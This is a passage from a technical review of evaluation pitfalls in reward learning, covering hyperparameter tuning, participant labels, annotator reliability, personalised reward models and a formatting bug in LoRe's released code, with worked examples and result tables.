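With access to the true return, the adversarial algorithm is ahead on two of the four tasks. With the borrowed settings, it fails on all four, while copying still works well on three. Hopper was an unusually bad source of settings for the adversarial algorithm, which did much better with settings from the other hand tasks. But the table shows that equal access to the true return can favour one algorithm, because an algorithm more sensitive to its settings benefits more from tuning.

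The number of hyperparameter settings tried can also change which method wins. Suppose that method A scores 90 with one setting in 20 and 50 with all the others, while method B always scores 70. With five random settings, A's best score is 59 on average, so B wins. With 50 settings, A's average best score is 87, so A wins. *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (2020) therefore reports the expected score of the best model from a fixed number of random settings. For another task, it tunes the learning rate on a competing method and uses that rate for every method, including the new one, so better tuning is unlikely to explain a win for the new method.

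Choosing the highest of several noisy scores also overstates performance. If 25 settings are equally good and their measured scores have a standard deviation of 5 points, the highest-scoring one will look about 10 points better than it is. Scoring new training runs with the chosen setting removes this error, but not the benefit of having used the true return to choose it.

Researchers continued to tune on the true reward after Hussenot and colleagues' paper. *A Comparison of Imitation Learning Algorithms for Bimanual Manipulation* (2024) chose the main settings for each algorithm by the highest average reward in any of ten evaluations during training. Because the procedure is broadly the same for each algorithm, tuning this way is less of a problem for comparing them than for predicting how well they would work without a reward function.

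### Changing only the reward model

For language models, researchers can isolate the effect of the reward model by training identical policies on different ones. *EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) did this with generative reward models, which write a critique of two answers before choosing between them. These models can choose the right answer for bad reasons, so EnGRICH uses a small set of human critiques to train a second model. The second model lists the points that a good critique should cover and checks whether the reward model's critique covers them. The reward model gets extra credit for a sound critique if its choice is also right. After training, it works without the second model.

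The training data consist of 60,000 comparisons, 12,000 of them with human critiques. The baselines did not all use the same data, as the table shows. GRPO is a reinforcement learning algorithm, used here with rewards only for the right choice and the right format. RC-GRPO needs a human critique for every comparison, so it could train on only a fifth of the data. RM-NLHF learns from the similarity between the model's critiques and human ones, and extends this to the comparisons without human critiques. The scores are averages over seven reward model benchmarks, for two starting models.

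| Training method | Comparisons | Human critiques | Score, Qwen3-4B | Score, Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 60,000 | 0 | 65.93 | 67.44 |
| RC-GRPO | 12,000 | 12,000 | 65.86 | 66.60 |
| RM-NLHF | 60,000 | 12,000 | 66.25 | 67.21 |
| EnGRICH | 60,000 | 12,000 | 69.22 | 70.32 |

EnGRICH scored about 3 points higher than GRPO, but that comparison alone can't establish whether the gain came from the critiques or from the method. RM-NLHF helps separate the two because it was given the same comparisons and critiques as EnGRICH. It scored 0.32 points above GRPO with one starting model and 0.23 below with the other, so the critiques alone made almost no difference. Most of EnGRICH's gain therefore seems to come from how it uses them. But EnGRICH also learned from checklists and labels written by a larger language model, Qwen3.7-Max, and these may explain some of its lead over RM-NLHF.

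Li and colleagues also varied the information while keeping the method fixed. They trained EnGRICH on the same 60,000 comparisons with 0, 3,000, 6,000 or 12,000 critiques, and its benchmark results improved as the number of critiques rose. Simply enlarging the dataset would have added comparisons along with the critiques.

For the policy test, Li and colleagues used the reward models based on Gemma3-12B. They started every policy from the same language model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, and trained each one for 100 steps on the same set of prompts. Before training, the language model scored 84.84 on IFEval, 39.63 on AlpacaEval 2 and 15.24 on Arena-Hard v2. The table shows how many points each policy gained or lost.

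| Reward model | Change on IFEval | Change on AlpacaEval 2 | Change on Arena-Hard v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | −1.11 | +0.91 | +3.95 |
| RC-GRPO | −1.29 | +0.58 | +3.63 |
| RM-NLHF | −0.74 | +0.80 | +4.50 |
| EnGRICH | +2.22 | +3.17 | +6.19 |

The policy trained with the EnGRICH reward model did best on all three tests, and it was the only one that followed precise instructions (IFEval) better than the starting policy. Differences in policy training can't explain this, except by chance. The lineage effect that Malik and colleagues found can't explain it either, since all four reward models come from the same base, which is different from the policy's base. But the design doesn't separate the effect of the method from the effect of its information, because each reward model was trained on its own data.

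The scores also come from benchmarks instead of a true reward, and the main results give one score per policy without a range across seeds. Training every policy for 100 steps makes the comparison fair at that point, but with longer training the ranking might change, as it did in the invented best-of-n example.

### When unequal comparisons are fair

A developer choosing between systems may not care why one is better. If the extra information will also be available in deployment, the developer should compare the system that uses it as a whole, because taking the information away would test something nobody plans to run. Hussenot and colleagues similarly argue that researchers should tune an algorithm's settings under the conditions in which it will be used. This rules out tuning on a true reward that users won't have, but allows using anything they will have.

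A developer deciding what to adopt may still need more than two scores. In the two-by-two example, adding the information to the old method raises the score from 60 to 72, and switching to the new method as well raises it to 74. If the new method is expensive to run, the last 2 points may not be worth it, but a developer who compared only 60 with 74 would not see that the old method can reach 72.

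The defence fails for information that is available only in an experiment. Nobody will know what a real person wanted in 7,000 earlier tasks, so Algorithm 1's result with known rewards is mainly of theoretical interest. Ghosal and colleagues' calibration is a more realistic version because researchers can ask people to pursue a stated goal for a few tasks, though Ghosal and colleagues caution that this may be difficult in some settings.

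The purpose of a comparison affects which models to include. In Li and colleagues' benchmark results, UniRRM-14B, a publicly available reward model, averaged 71.15, more than either version of EnGRICH. Li and colleagues list it for reference only, because its training data and starting model are different. That is right for judging their method, but a developer who wants a ready-made reward model and trusts these benchmarks has good reason to prefer UniRRM-14B.

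## What participant labels add to a reward model

A participant label links the judgements in a dataset that came from the same person or group, without adding any new ones. Researchers can then check whether people disagree at random or in a consistent pattern. A pooled model, which treats all the data as one person's, can represent disagreement only as noise.

### A minority with stronger preferences

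Suppose 70% of people value answer A over answer B by 1, and the other 30% value B over A by 3. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the majority picks A 73.1% of the time and the minority picks it 4.7% of the time, so A gets 52.6% of all choices. A pooled model fitted to these choices scores A above B by log(0.526/0.474), or 0.10, and a policy optimised on it always gives A. But A's average advantage is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, so B is better on average.

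A model with group labels can apply the same formula to each group separately. It recovers A's advantage as log(0.731/0.269) = 1 in the majority and log(0.047/0.953) = −3 in the minority. The weighted average favours B. If the system can also identify each user's group, it can give A to the majority and B to the minority.

| Group labels | Resulting policy | Average true reward, compared with always giving B |
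|---|---|---|
| None | Always A | −0.2 |
| During training only | Always B | 0 |
| During training and use | A for the majority, B for the minority | 0.7 |

Labels in training alone are therefore worth 0.2 here, and identifying the user's group as well is worth another 0.7.

The calculation assumes that both groups' values are on the same scale and that their choices are equally noisy. Choices depend only on the product of a person's values and their rationality coefficient. If the minority valued B over A by just 1 but had a coefficient of 3, it would still pick A 4.7% of the time. A's average advantage would then be 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, and A would be the better answer. More comparisons between A and B could not distinguish these two cases, even with perfect labels.

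### Individual labels, group labels and clusters

An individual label, such as an annotator number, links one person's records. In the example, someone who picks B once still has a 40% chance of belonging to the majority, but after three independent choices of B, the chance is only 5%. If each person gives only one judgement, there are no records to link, so individual labels add no information, even with ten thousand judgements.

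Two judgements per person are enough to show that tastes differ across the population. If people judged A against B twice, 69.8% would give the same answer both times. If everyone had the slight preference of 0.10 that the pooled model estimates, only 50.1% would. This check assumes independent errors, so a person who misreads the question the same way twice will look like someone with a different taste.

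A group label connects judgements from different people, so it can help even when each person gives only one. But preferences have to differ between the groups. If every age group contained the same 70/30 mix, A would get 52.6% of the choices in each, and age labels would be useless.

Researchers can also let an algorithm infer clusters, usually from individually labelled records. This can find groups that nobody thought to ask about, but the clusters may reflect differences unrelated to what people want.

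### Hidden context and the Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use "hidden context" for information that affects people's judgements but is not an input to the reward model, such as an annotator's identity or the instructions the annotator was following. They imagine a chatbot that advises school students on college admissions. Most of its users have high incomes and prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Training on their feedback makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which helps most users slightly but badly harms the students who need the grant.

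Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that a pooled Bradley-Terry model ranks answers by their Borda count, a score used in voting:

BC(a) = average over answers b of P(a preferred to b).

The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward model that can represent any function. With only two answers, the one chosen more than half the time has the higher Borda count, so the pooled model picks A in the 70/30 example. Fitting a model to numerical ratings by least squares would instead recover each answer's average value.

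*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out that the Borda count can also reject an answer that wins a majority against every other answer. If 60% of people rank three answers X, Y, Z and 40% rank them Y, Z, X, then X gets 60% of the choices against each rival. But Y gets 40% against X and 100% against Z, for an average of 70%, so Y has the higher Borda count.

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the pooled model ranks a mediocre answer first. Everyone values a medium-length summary at 1. A third of people value a long summary at 4 and a short one at 0, another third value short at 4 and long at 0, and the rest value both at 0. Long and short each have an average value of 1.33, but medium gets 50.3% of the choices against each of them, so the pooled model ranks it highest.

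The winner can even depend on which answers the researchers chose to compare. In another of Shirali and colleagues' examples, two equally large groups value three answers as follows:

| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Group 2 | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| Average | 4.5 | 5 | 4 |

If answer 3 makes up 2% of the answers in the dataset and the other two are equally common, the pooled model prefers answer 2. If answer 3 makes up 4%, the model prefers answer 1. More data would not fix this, because the result assumes an unlimited amount.

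A model without participant labels can still detect some disagreement. Siththaranjan and colleagues' method estimates a distribution of scores for each answer instead of a single score. When they tested it on data that mixed judgements about helpfulness with judgements about harmlessness, it identified the conflict between the two. But a wide distribution shows only that people disagree about an answer, so a developer who wants to serve each group would still need to know which answers each group prefers.

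### How much linking is enough?

Shirali and colleagues proved that no method can learn from anonymous comparisons which answer has the highest average value. The choices in the 70/30 example look exactly like those of a population in which everyone prefers A by 0.10, so a method can't tell the two populations apart, even though B is better on average for the 70/30 population and A is better for the other.

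Adding 5 to all of one group's values leaves its choices unchanged, but it may change which group is worst off. A rule that helps the worst-off group therefore depends on information that can't be learned from choices. Shirali and colleagues proved, under weak assumptions, that only weighted averages avoid this problem, which is a reason to aim for the average. The weights remain a matter of judgement. *Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024) instead looks for policies that cannot be improved for one group without harming another. In the 70/30 example, always giving A and always giving B both meet this standard, so choosing between them still requires weights.

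Linking even a few judgements to the same person helps somewhat. Shirali and colleagues use pairs of judgements by the same person to estimate how much preferences vary, then correct the Bradley-Terry formula for that variation. In the 70/30 example, the uncorrected formula uses the true average of −0.2 to predict a 45.0% share for A, but the actual share is 52.6%. The correction raises the prediction to 49.2%, closing just over half the gap. A model fitted with the corrected formula would still favour A. In their experiments, a stronger correction than the theory suggests worked better.

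If every group judges every pair, the average can be learned exactly. Take two equally large groups in which A's advantages over B are d₁ and d₂. The odds that both pick A rather than both picking B are exp(d₁ + d₂). With advantages of 1 and −3, the odds are 0.14 to 1, so B is better on average. But this calculation uses only the cases where the groups agree, which are 29% of the total. Shirali and colleagues proved that methods which train a policy directly on comparisons, with no separate reward model, must waste data in this way to learn the right policy. The alternative is to train a reward model for each group, which requires more training and storage.

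Questions that ask for more than one comparison can also show which comparisons came from the same person. For example, a ranking of three answers contains three comparisons by one person. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, argue that judgements over three answers are necessary when nobody has recorded how annotators differ.

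Siththaranjan and colleagues show that annotators can have a reason to misreport their preferences to a pooled model. They can still have one when the model uses group labels. For example, if the minority picked A 1% of the time instead of 4.7%, the model would estimate the minority's preference for B at 4.6 instead of 3, and the minority would have more influence on the average.

### Inverse reinforcement learning with several demonstrators

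One person makes all the choices in a demonstration, so those choices are linked even without a participant label. This makes it easier to infer different goals from unlabelled demonstrations than from single comparisons.

If labels show who gave each demonstration, a researcher can fit a separate reward for each person, but may have little data for some of them. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf (2011), in *Bayesian Multitask Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treat the demonstrators' rewards as draws from a shared distribution and estimate that distribution along with the individual rewards. The more demonstrations a person gave, the more their estimated reward depends on their own behaviour rather than on what is typical of the group.

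Without labels, the algorithm has to infer which demonstrations share a goal. Babes, Marivate and colleagues (2011), in *Apprenticeship Learning about Multiple Intentions*, use expectation maximisation (EM):

1. Choose a number of groups, K, and guess a reward for each.
2. For each demonstration, calculate the probability that it came from each group.
3. Refit each group's reward, weighting the demonstrations by those probabilities.
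4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the rewards stop changing.

If a demonstration has a probability of 0.03 under one reward and 0.01 under another, and the groups are equally large, step 2 gives it a 75% probability of belonging to the first group. Individual labels would help because the algorithm could combine the evidence from all of a person's demonstrations before assigning that person to a group.

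Choi and Kim (2012), in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions*, remove the need to choose K, the number of groups. Their method always leaves some probability that a demonstration belongs to a new group, so the number can grow with the data. Such methods need much more computation, and researchers have rarely applied them to tasks with continuous states and actions.

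### Labels and group numbers in the CoMI-IRL comparison

*A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Mone, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert, 2026) introduces CoMI-IRL, which groups the demonstrations before learning any rewards. It trains a neural network to summarise each demonstration so that similar behaviour gets similar summaries. A clustering algorithm then forms the groups and determines how many there are, and an ordinary method such as GAIL or AIRL learns one reward per group.

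The experiments used five simulated robots, each with three or six expert policies that had different goals. Each policy supplied 100 demonstrations. CoMI-IRL received neither labels nor the number of groups. K-means, a standard clustering algorithm, needed the number of groups. Ess-InfoGAIL, which learns groups and rewards together, needed both the number of groups and labels for 1% of the demonstrations.

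The table shows the results when K-means and Ess-InfoGAIL were given the correct number of groups. The Rand index, adjusted for chance, is 1 for perfect grouping and about 0 for random grouping. The EPIC distance measures how far the learned rewards are from the true ones. All the rewards come from GAIL, except those for Ess-InfoGAIL, which come from a method based on GAIL.

| Task (true groups) | Rand index: K-means | Rand index: Ess-InfoGAIL | Rand index: CoMI-IRL | EPIC: K-means | EPIC: Ess-InfoGAIL | EPIC: CoMI-IRL |
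|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher (6) | 0.26 | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| Pusher (6) | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| Walker (3) | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.58 |
| Hopper (3) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| HalfCheetah (3) | 0.66 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.39 | 0.62 | 0.37 |

CoMI-IRL grouped the demonstrations at least as well as Ess-InfoGAIL in every task. Ess-InfoGAIL had labels that CoMI-IRL lacked, so the extra information can't explain CoMI-IRL's lead. Tuning might explain some of it, because Mone and colleagues used the published settings for Ess-InfoGAIL but tuned the other methods by hand, trying a few configurations. The comparison also doesn't show that the labels were worthless, since it didn't test CoMI-IRL with them.

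The comparison favoured CoMI-IRL much more when Ess-InfoGAIL was given the wrong number of groups. When Mone and colleagues set it to 12 groups and duplicated the labelled demonstrations to match, its Rand index fell to between 0.13 and 0.33. People who don't know the number of groups could easily make this mistake, but this test measures the effect of misleading information, unlike the table, where the information was correct.

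The comparison with K-means isolates the grouping method better, because both methods used the same settings for reward learning. CoMI-IRL grouped the Walker and HalfCheetah demonstrations far better than K-means, yet its learned rewards were hardly any closer to the true ones. In Pusher and Hopper, both methods grouped the demonstrations perfectly, which is as good as having correct labels. The EPIC distances were still about 0.5 in Pusher and 0.72 in Hopper, where the learned rewards were no closer to the true ones than uncorrelated rewards would be. More labels could not have helped in these two tasks, because the remaining error came from reward learning. Replacing GAIL with AIRL reduced CoMI-IRL's distances to 0.34 and 0.56.

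The choice of reward learner also affects the true returns. Mone and colleagues report that CoMI-IRL beat Ess-InfoGAIL significantly in every task. In Pusher, when Ess-InfoGAIL was given the correct number of groups, CoMI-IRL's average lead was 2.05 standard deviations of the paired differences with AIRL as its reward learner, but only 0.23 with GAIL. Much of the larger lead therefore seems to be due to AIRL. These returns come from policies trained during reward learning, not from a relearning test.

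In Reacher, CoMI-IRL found 12 groups where the experimenters had created six. The robot arm can reach each target with its elbow up or down, and CoMI-IRL separated the two. This is useful to someone who wants to control the elbow, but it splits demonstrations that have the same goal. A reward learned from elbow-up runs tends to penalise elbow-down runs, although the true reward depends only on the distance to the target. When Mone and colleagues combined the two elbow positions' rewards by taking the higher one, the EPIC distance with GAIL fell from 0.78 to 0.62, the same as for Ess-InfoGAIL.

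### Using labels to weigh annotators

Sometimes people want the same thing, but some judge it more carefully than others. Participant labels then make it possible to estimate who is reliable, even if nobody knows the right answers.

Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern (2024), in *Crowd-PrefRL*, do this with a technique called the spectral meta-learner. Each user judges every pair of clips, and the method compares users' answers. If one option is right as often as the other and errors are independent, the covariance between two users' answers, coded as 1 and −1, is

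(2p₁ − 1)(2p₂ − 1),

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares they get right. Two users who are right 90% of the time have a covariance of 0.64. One of them and a user who is right 60% of the time have a covariance of 0.16, and anyone paired with a guesser has 0. From many such covariances, the method estimates a weight for each user and takes a weighted vote.

If one user is right 90% of the time and two others are each right 60% of the time, a simple majority vote is right 79% of the time. With weights of 0.8, 0.2 and 0.2, the most accurate user always decides the outcome, so the vote is right 90% of the time.

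Chhan and colleagues simulated crowds of 7, 11 and 15 users, most with error rates between 15% and 40%. Weighted votes had a lower error rate than majority votes in about 90% of the crowds, usually by no more than 4 percentage points. The advantage was larger when users differed more in reliability.

They then trained policies on three simulated robot tasks, using labels from two crowds. For the first, a crowd of 15, they expected weighting to reduce label errors by about 4 points. Weighted votes from this crowd led to higher true returns than majority votes in all three tasks. In two of the tasks, the weighted-vote returns were close to those from error-free labels. For the second crowd, they expected weighting to make little difference to label errors, and the returns from weighted and majority votes were closer together.

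Both methods received the same answers, so the comparison isolates the benefit of using participant labels to weigh them. The evidence is limited, though. Chhan and colleagues ran each method ten times per task and left out the two best and two worst runs, which makes the results look less variable than they were. They also didn't test a pooled reward model trained on all 15 individual answers, which would have kept the difference between an 8–7 vote and a 15–0 vote. The method requires every user to judge every pair, which is expensive with real people.

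*Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues, August 2026) proposes a method that estimates rewards and workers' reliability together and doesn't need everyone to judge the same pairs. The method assumes that all workers share the same rewards, but gives each worker their own rationality coefficient in the Bradley-Terry formula. This coefficient, called the worker's competency, is 1 for an ideal worker, 0 for someone who clicks at random and −1 for someone who deliberately reverses their answers. Doubling all the rewards and halving all the competencies leaves every probability unchanged, so the method fixes the scale of the rewards. This ambiguity also arises in the 70/30 example, but it does less harm here because rescaling the shared reward function doesn't change its ranking.

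The tests used two datasets with known answers. In one, 4,091 workers judged which of two faces was older, and in the other, 624 workers judged which of two passages was harder to read. The table shows how often each method put two items in the right order. CrowdBT is an earlier method that also estimates each worker's competence.

| Method | Uses worker labels? | Faces | Passages |
|---|---|---|---|
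| Pooled Bradley-Terry | No | 79.01% | 68.04% |
| CrowdBT | Yes | 79.17% | 70.02% |
| Shejole and colleagues' method | Yes | 79.21% | 69.59% |

The labels made almost no difference for faces and raised accuracy by up to 2 points for passages. One likely reason they helped so little on faces is that the dataset's creators had already removed workers who failed easy test questions. When Shejole and colleagues added artificial spammers until they made up 44% of the workers, the pooled model got much worse, while methods that estimated competence worsened far less. With simulated workers and few comparisons, estimating competence sometimes reduced accuracy slightly, because the extra parameters added noise. Shejole and colleagues did not train policies on the rewards, so the effect on true return is unknown.

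### Different tastes or bad answers?

A model of reliability can treat a minority's taste as error when a question has no correct answer, as is the case for many questions asked of chatbot users. Judging age from a face is different because the person has a true age, so a worker who disagrees with it is wrong.

The 70/30 example can be extended to many pairs of answers, with the minority's preferences always opposite to the majority's and three times as strong. Shejole and colleagues' model can fit these choices perfectly with a single reward function. It gives the majority a competency of 1/3 and the minority a competency of −1, as if 30% of people were lying, which makes A the right answer. A model with one reward function per group fits the same labelled data equally well and chooses B. The researcher can see from the labels that the disagreement is consistent, but still has to decide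 whether it counts as error.

Chhan and colleagues' method can at least reveal a minority. They simulated 11 users who wanted a hopping robot to move forward and 4 who wanted it to jump high. The minority's weights were clearly separate from the majority's when the clips came from a partly trained robot. With clips from a better-trained robot, good runs satisfied both groups, so the weights no longer separated them. With 150 users and clips from the partly trained robot, an algorithm found both groups automatically. Voting separately within each group then gave error rates of about 1% for the minority and 0% for the majority. Chhan and colleagues left open how an agent should balance the two groups' wishes.

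Test questions whose answers both groups should accept can help distinguish taste from carelessness. Someone who answers these questions correctly and still consistently prefers B is probably not guessing or reversing their answers, so giving their judgements less weight would understate a real preference in the data.

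## Whether participant labels improve personalised reward models

A personalised reward model uses participant labels to learn a separate reward for each user from the few judgements that person gives. Several studies report that this works, but a newer one finds no benefit on two large datasets of human feedback.

### Three ways to represent a user

The most direct way to use participant labels is a user embedding, a list of numbers that the model stores for each user and adjusts during training. In the PAL method, these numbers mark the user's ideal point, and an answer's reward depends on how close it is to that point.

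Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, infer the numbers from past choices instead. Their method, VPL, has two networks. The first takes a few of a person's comparisons and estimates a latent variable z, a numerical summary of that person's taste. The second takes z and an answer and outputs a reward. Training adjusts both networks together so that the rewards predict the person's other choices. VPL requires the choices to be grouped by person but doesn't use the person's identity, so it can handle a new user without further training.

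The third way is to learn a few reward functions that everyone shares and give each user their own weights:

r_u = w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + … + w_K R_K.

Suppose R₁ measures detail and R₂ measures warmth, and answer A scores 2 points higher than answer B on detail but 1 point lower on warmth. A user who gives detail a weight of 1 and warmth a weight of 0.5 values A more by 2 − 0.5 = 1.5, so the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that they pick A 82% of the time. For a user with weights of −0.5 and 1, A is worth 2 less than B, and the formula predicts that they pick it 12% of the time.

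Two methods of this kind are LoRe (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) and PReF, from *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025). LoRe requires each user's weights to be zero or more and add up to 1, while PReF also allows negative weights. Sharing the reward functions reduces how much the model has to learn about each person. LoRe represents an answer by 4,096 numbers, so a separate linear reward would need 4,096 weights per user, whereas with eight shared reward functions each user needs only eight.

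### Seen users, new users and what the baselines lack

In a test on seen users, the model predicts new choices by people whose earlier choices were in the training data. For new users, who were not in the training data, the model is given a few of their choices. LoRe and PReF then freeze the shared reward functions and fit only the new user's weights.

| Baseline | What it lacks compared with a personalised model |
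|---|---|
| Existing reward model, used unchanged | All the new preference data |
| Pooled model | Labels and, in tests on new users, those users' own examples |
| One model per user | Everyone else's data |

With new users, a personalised model therefore differs from a pooled model both in personalising and in receiving more data. In LoRe's test on PRISM, the 643 new users supplied about 3.9 comparisons each, or about 2,500 in total, roughly as many as in the whole training set. The pooled model received none of them, although it could have used them to learn what people generally prefer.

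### Results in favour of labels

VPL has the most direct evidence, because Poddar and colleagues trained policies on the learned rewards and scored those policies by each simulated user's true reward. The tasks were to reach a user's preferred place in a maze, put a box or a bowl where the user wanted it, and tidy a kitchen by the user's own system. The baselines were a pooled model and Siththaranjan and colleagues' method, which estimates a distribution of scores, and neither could use a test user's past choices. VPL had a higher success rate than both in every task, averaged over five seeds. In the maze, it performed nearly as well as a policy with access to every user's true reward.

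A pooled model has almost no chance of doing well on these tasks, because if half the users want one place and half want another, a policy that can't tell them apart satisfies only half of them on average. The results show that VPL can recover large, clear differences between users and that a policy can use them.

Training one policy for many users was harder because the learned rewards had very different scales for different values of z. Poddar and colleagues replaced each reward with the average probability that the user would prefer that state to others in the data. This average is a Borda count for a single user, so it always lies between 0 and 1, and using it led to better policies. Asking each new user the most informative questions halved the number of answers needed for the same performance.

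In language tests with models based on GPT-2, VPL predicted choices as follows:

| Simulated users | Pooled model | Distribution of scores | VPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two users who rank pets, all pairs | 94.9% | 95.0% | 100% |
| Same users, only pairs on which they disagree | 63.3% | 70.6% | 100% |
| One type values helpfulness, the other honesty | 49.8% | 49.6% | 74.8% |
| Four types, each valuing a different quality | 53.5% | 52.9% | 61.5% |

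The last two datasets leave out the pairs on which all users agree, which explains why the pooled model is close to chance. In the pets data, leaving out such pairs raises VPL's lead from 5 points to 37.

PReF's main tests also used simulated people. In one dataset, a language model played 84 users, each with two traits such as liking short answers. The other dataset started from PRISM. PReF needs several people to judge the same pair of answers, which PRISM's participants did not do, so Shenfeld and colleagues had language models play those participants and add about 50 judgements per prompt.

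With fewer than ten answers from a new user, PReF improved AUC, a measure of how well a model predicts choices, by 10–15% over a single shared reward. Its win rate against the original model's answers was about 10% better on PRISM and over 25% better on the other dataset. Training a separate model for each user worked badly because each model learned only from one person's answers. This approach needed about 25 times as much data to match PReF.

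Shenfeld and colleagues also compared PReF with VPL and PAL, giving each method the same number of tuning experiments. After 5 answers, PReF scored 77% and VPL 78%. After 20, PReF scored 85%, VPL 80% and PAL 61%. These figures are AUC according to the paper's text, but win rates according to the table's caption. All three methods could use labels, so the comparison doesn't show how much labels help.

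In a smaller test, 28 human volunteers each compared 30 pairs of answers. PReF learned from the first 15 choices, and in the last 15 each volunteer chose between an ordinary GPT-4o answer and a version adapted to them. They preferred the adapted version 67% of the time, with a 95% interval of 57.4% to 76.6%. This is good evidence that the adapted answers were better, but not that adapting them to each individual made them so. If most volunteers liked shorter answers, for example, shortening every answer would have produced a similar result. To rule this out, the test would have needed some volunteers to judge answers adapted to someone else.

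LoRe's published results cover both seen and new users. They are averages over 20 random splits:

| Data | Pooled, seen users | LoRe, seen users | Pooled, new users | LoRe, new users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated users, very diverse | 86.3% | 94.3% | 86.4% | 93.3% |
| Simulated users, nearly uniform | 93.2% | 96.0% | 93.1% | 96.1% |
| Reddit summaries, 40 workers | 63.2% | 66.2% | 64.3% | 66.7% |
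| PRISM, 1,286 participants | 64.0% | 71.0% | 61.0% | 71.0% |

The simulated users suit LoRe unusually well because Bose and colleagues built each one by mixing the scores of ten reward models, with positive weights that add up to 1, which is exactly the structure LoRe assumes. The Reddit gains of 2 to 3 points come from data on real workers. In the most striking result, on PRISM, about four examples per person seem to have raised accuracy for new users by 10 points, but there is reason to doubt this.

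### Removing the per-user part

Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, split each user's weights into a part that everyone shares and a personal deviation:

w_u = w̄ + δ_u.

Reward Basis Decomposition (RBD) penalises large values of both parts and allows negative weights. After training the full model, its developers could set every δ_u to zero and measure accuracy again.

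RBD was tested on PRISM and on Community Alignment, a dataset with about 15,000 participants in five countries. The Community Alignment test used 200 people who had judged in English, with a median of 225 comparisons each. Skywork, the reward model RBD started from, predicted 64.0% of these people's held-out choices, and RBD predicted about 67%.

Removing the personal deviations lowered accuracy by 0.07 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 0.19 points across runs, so the whole 3-point gain came from the shared part. Removing the penalty on the deviations made no difference, so the penalty does not explain why they failed to help. The deviations did not improve accuracy even for people with more than 200 or 250 comparisons.

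Eldagla and colleagues also predicted each person's choices with a reward fitted to another, randomly chosen person. On both PRISM and Community Alignment, this worked as well as using the person's own reward. They also split 941 Community Alignment users into two halves and fitted one shared reward to each half. The reward from one half predicted the other half's choices almost as well as that half's own reward (67.0% against 67.2%).

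For the test on new users, they fitted the shared part to 140 people, froze it, and learned deviations for 60 others:

| Examples per new user | Original reward model | Shared part only | With personal deviation | Effect of the deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 63.8% | 66.6% | 65.4% | −1.2 ± 1.3 points |
| 10 | 63.8% | 66.6% | 65.5% | −1.1 ± 1.0 points |
| 25 | 63.8% | 66.6% | 66.3% | −0.3 ± 0.4 points |
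| 50 | 63.8% | 66.6% | 66.1% | −0.5 ± 0.3 points |

The personalised model gained 2.5 points over the original model after 25 examples, but its shared part alone did slightly better without any examples from the new users. Someone who compared only the original and personalised models would miss this and might credit the gain to personalisation.

### Could the method have found differences?

A method that never finds personal differences would produce the same null result, so Eldagla and colleagues tested RBD on data with known differences. They simulated 60 users who liked or disliked qualities such as formatting, and had all of them judge answers from the same pool. If each user had judged answers written specially for them, a single reward could have succeeded by learning to recognise those answers, without learning who liked what.

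In one run, a single reward for everyone predicted 52.2% of choices, while each user's own reward predicted 91.1%. Averaged over four runs, using another user's reward instead of the user's own lowered accuracy by 40 percentage points. Identifying users was harder than predicting their choices. Even here, RBD's reward for a user was closer to that user's true reward than to any other user's in only about half the cases.

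In a second control, Eldagla and colleagues used PRISM's real answers but divided users into two groups and altered the answers' numerical representations so that the groups had opposite preferences along a chosen direction. With 15 comparisons per user, this change raised accuracy from 54% to 83%. Personal rewards reached 88%, compared with 57% for a single reward. PRISM's small amount of data per person is therefore enough to find some differences between users.

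However, the injected difference was large, at half the typical distance between the representations of two answers. If those distances were spread evenly over all 4,096 dimensions, the typical component in any one direction would be 1/64 of the distance, so the injected signal would be 32 times as strong as that component. Two opposed groups are also easier to find than a thousand slightly different tastes. The next lower strength the study reports is zero, so we don't know how weak a difference RBD could detect.

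### The bug behind LoRe's published figures

RBD's results seem to contradict LoRe's 71.0% on PRISM. Eldagla and colleagues found that LoRe's released code stored each preferred answer as plain text and each rejected answer as a list, so the rejected answers reached the model with brackets and quotation marks around them. A model could pick the preferred answer from this formatting alone, in both training and held-out pairs.

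With the formatting corrected, LoRe's held-out accuracy fell from about 98% to about 59%, no better than the original reward model. Eldagla and colleagues, citing private correspondence with LoRe's developers, attribute the higher published accuracy to this bug. Readers can check the code but not the correspondence. It is also unclear how the bug produced the published 71.0%, which is far below 98%. A pooled model trained on the same text could have exploited the brackets too, yet its published accuracy was only 64.0% for seen users and 61.0% for new ones. Eldagla and colleagues give no corrected figures for the simulated users or the Reddit workers.

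On the corrected Community Alignment data, LoRe did about 3 points worse than the original reward model. It predicted 99.5% of the training choices but only 61% of the held-out ones, so it had mostly memorised the training data. RBD's penalties prevented this. Both methods had labels, so the difference between them is mainly due to regularisation and is not evidence about labels.

### What the null result leaves open

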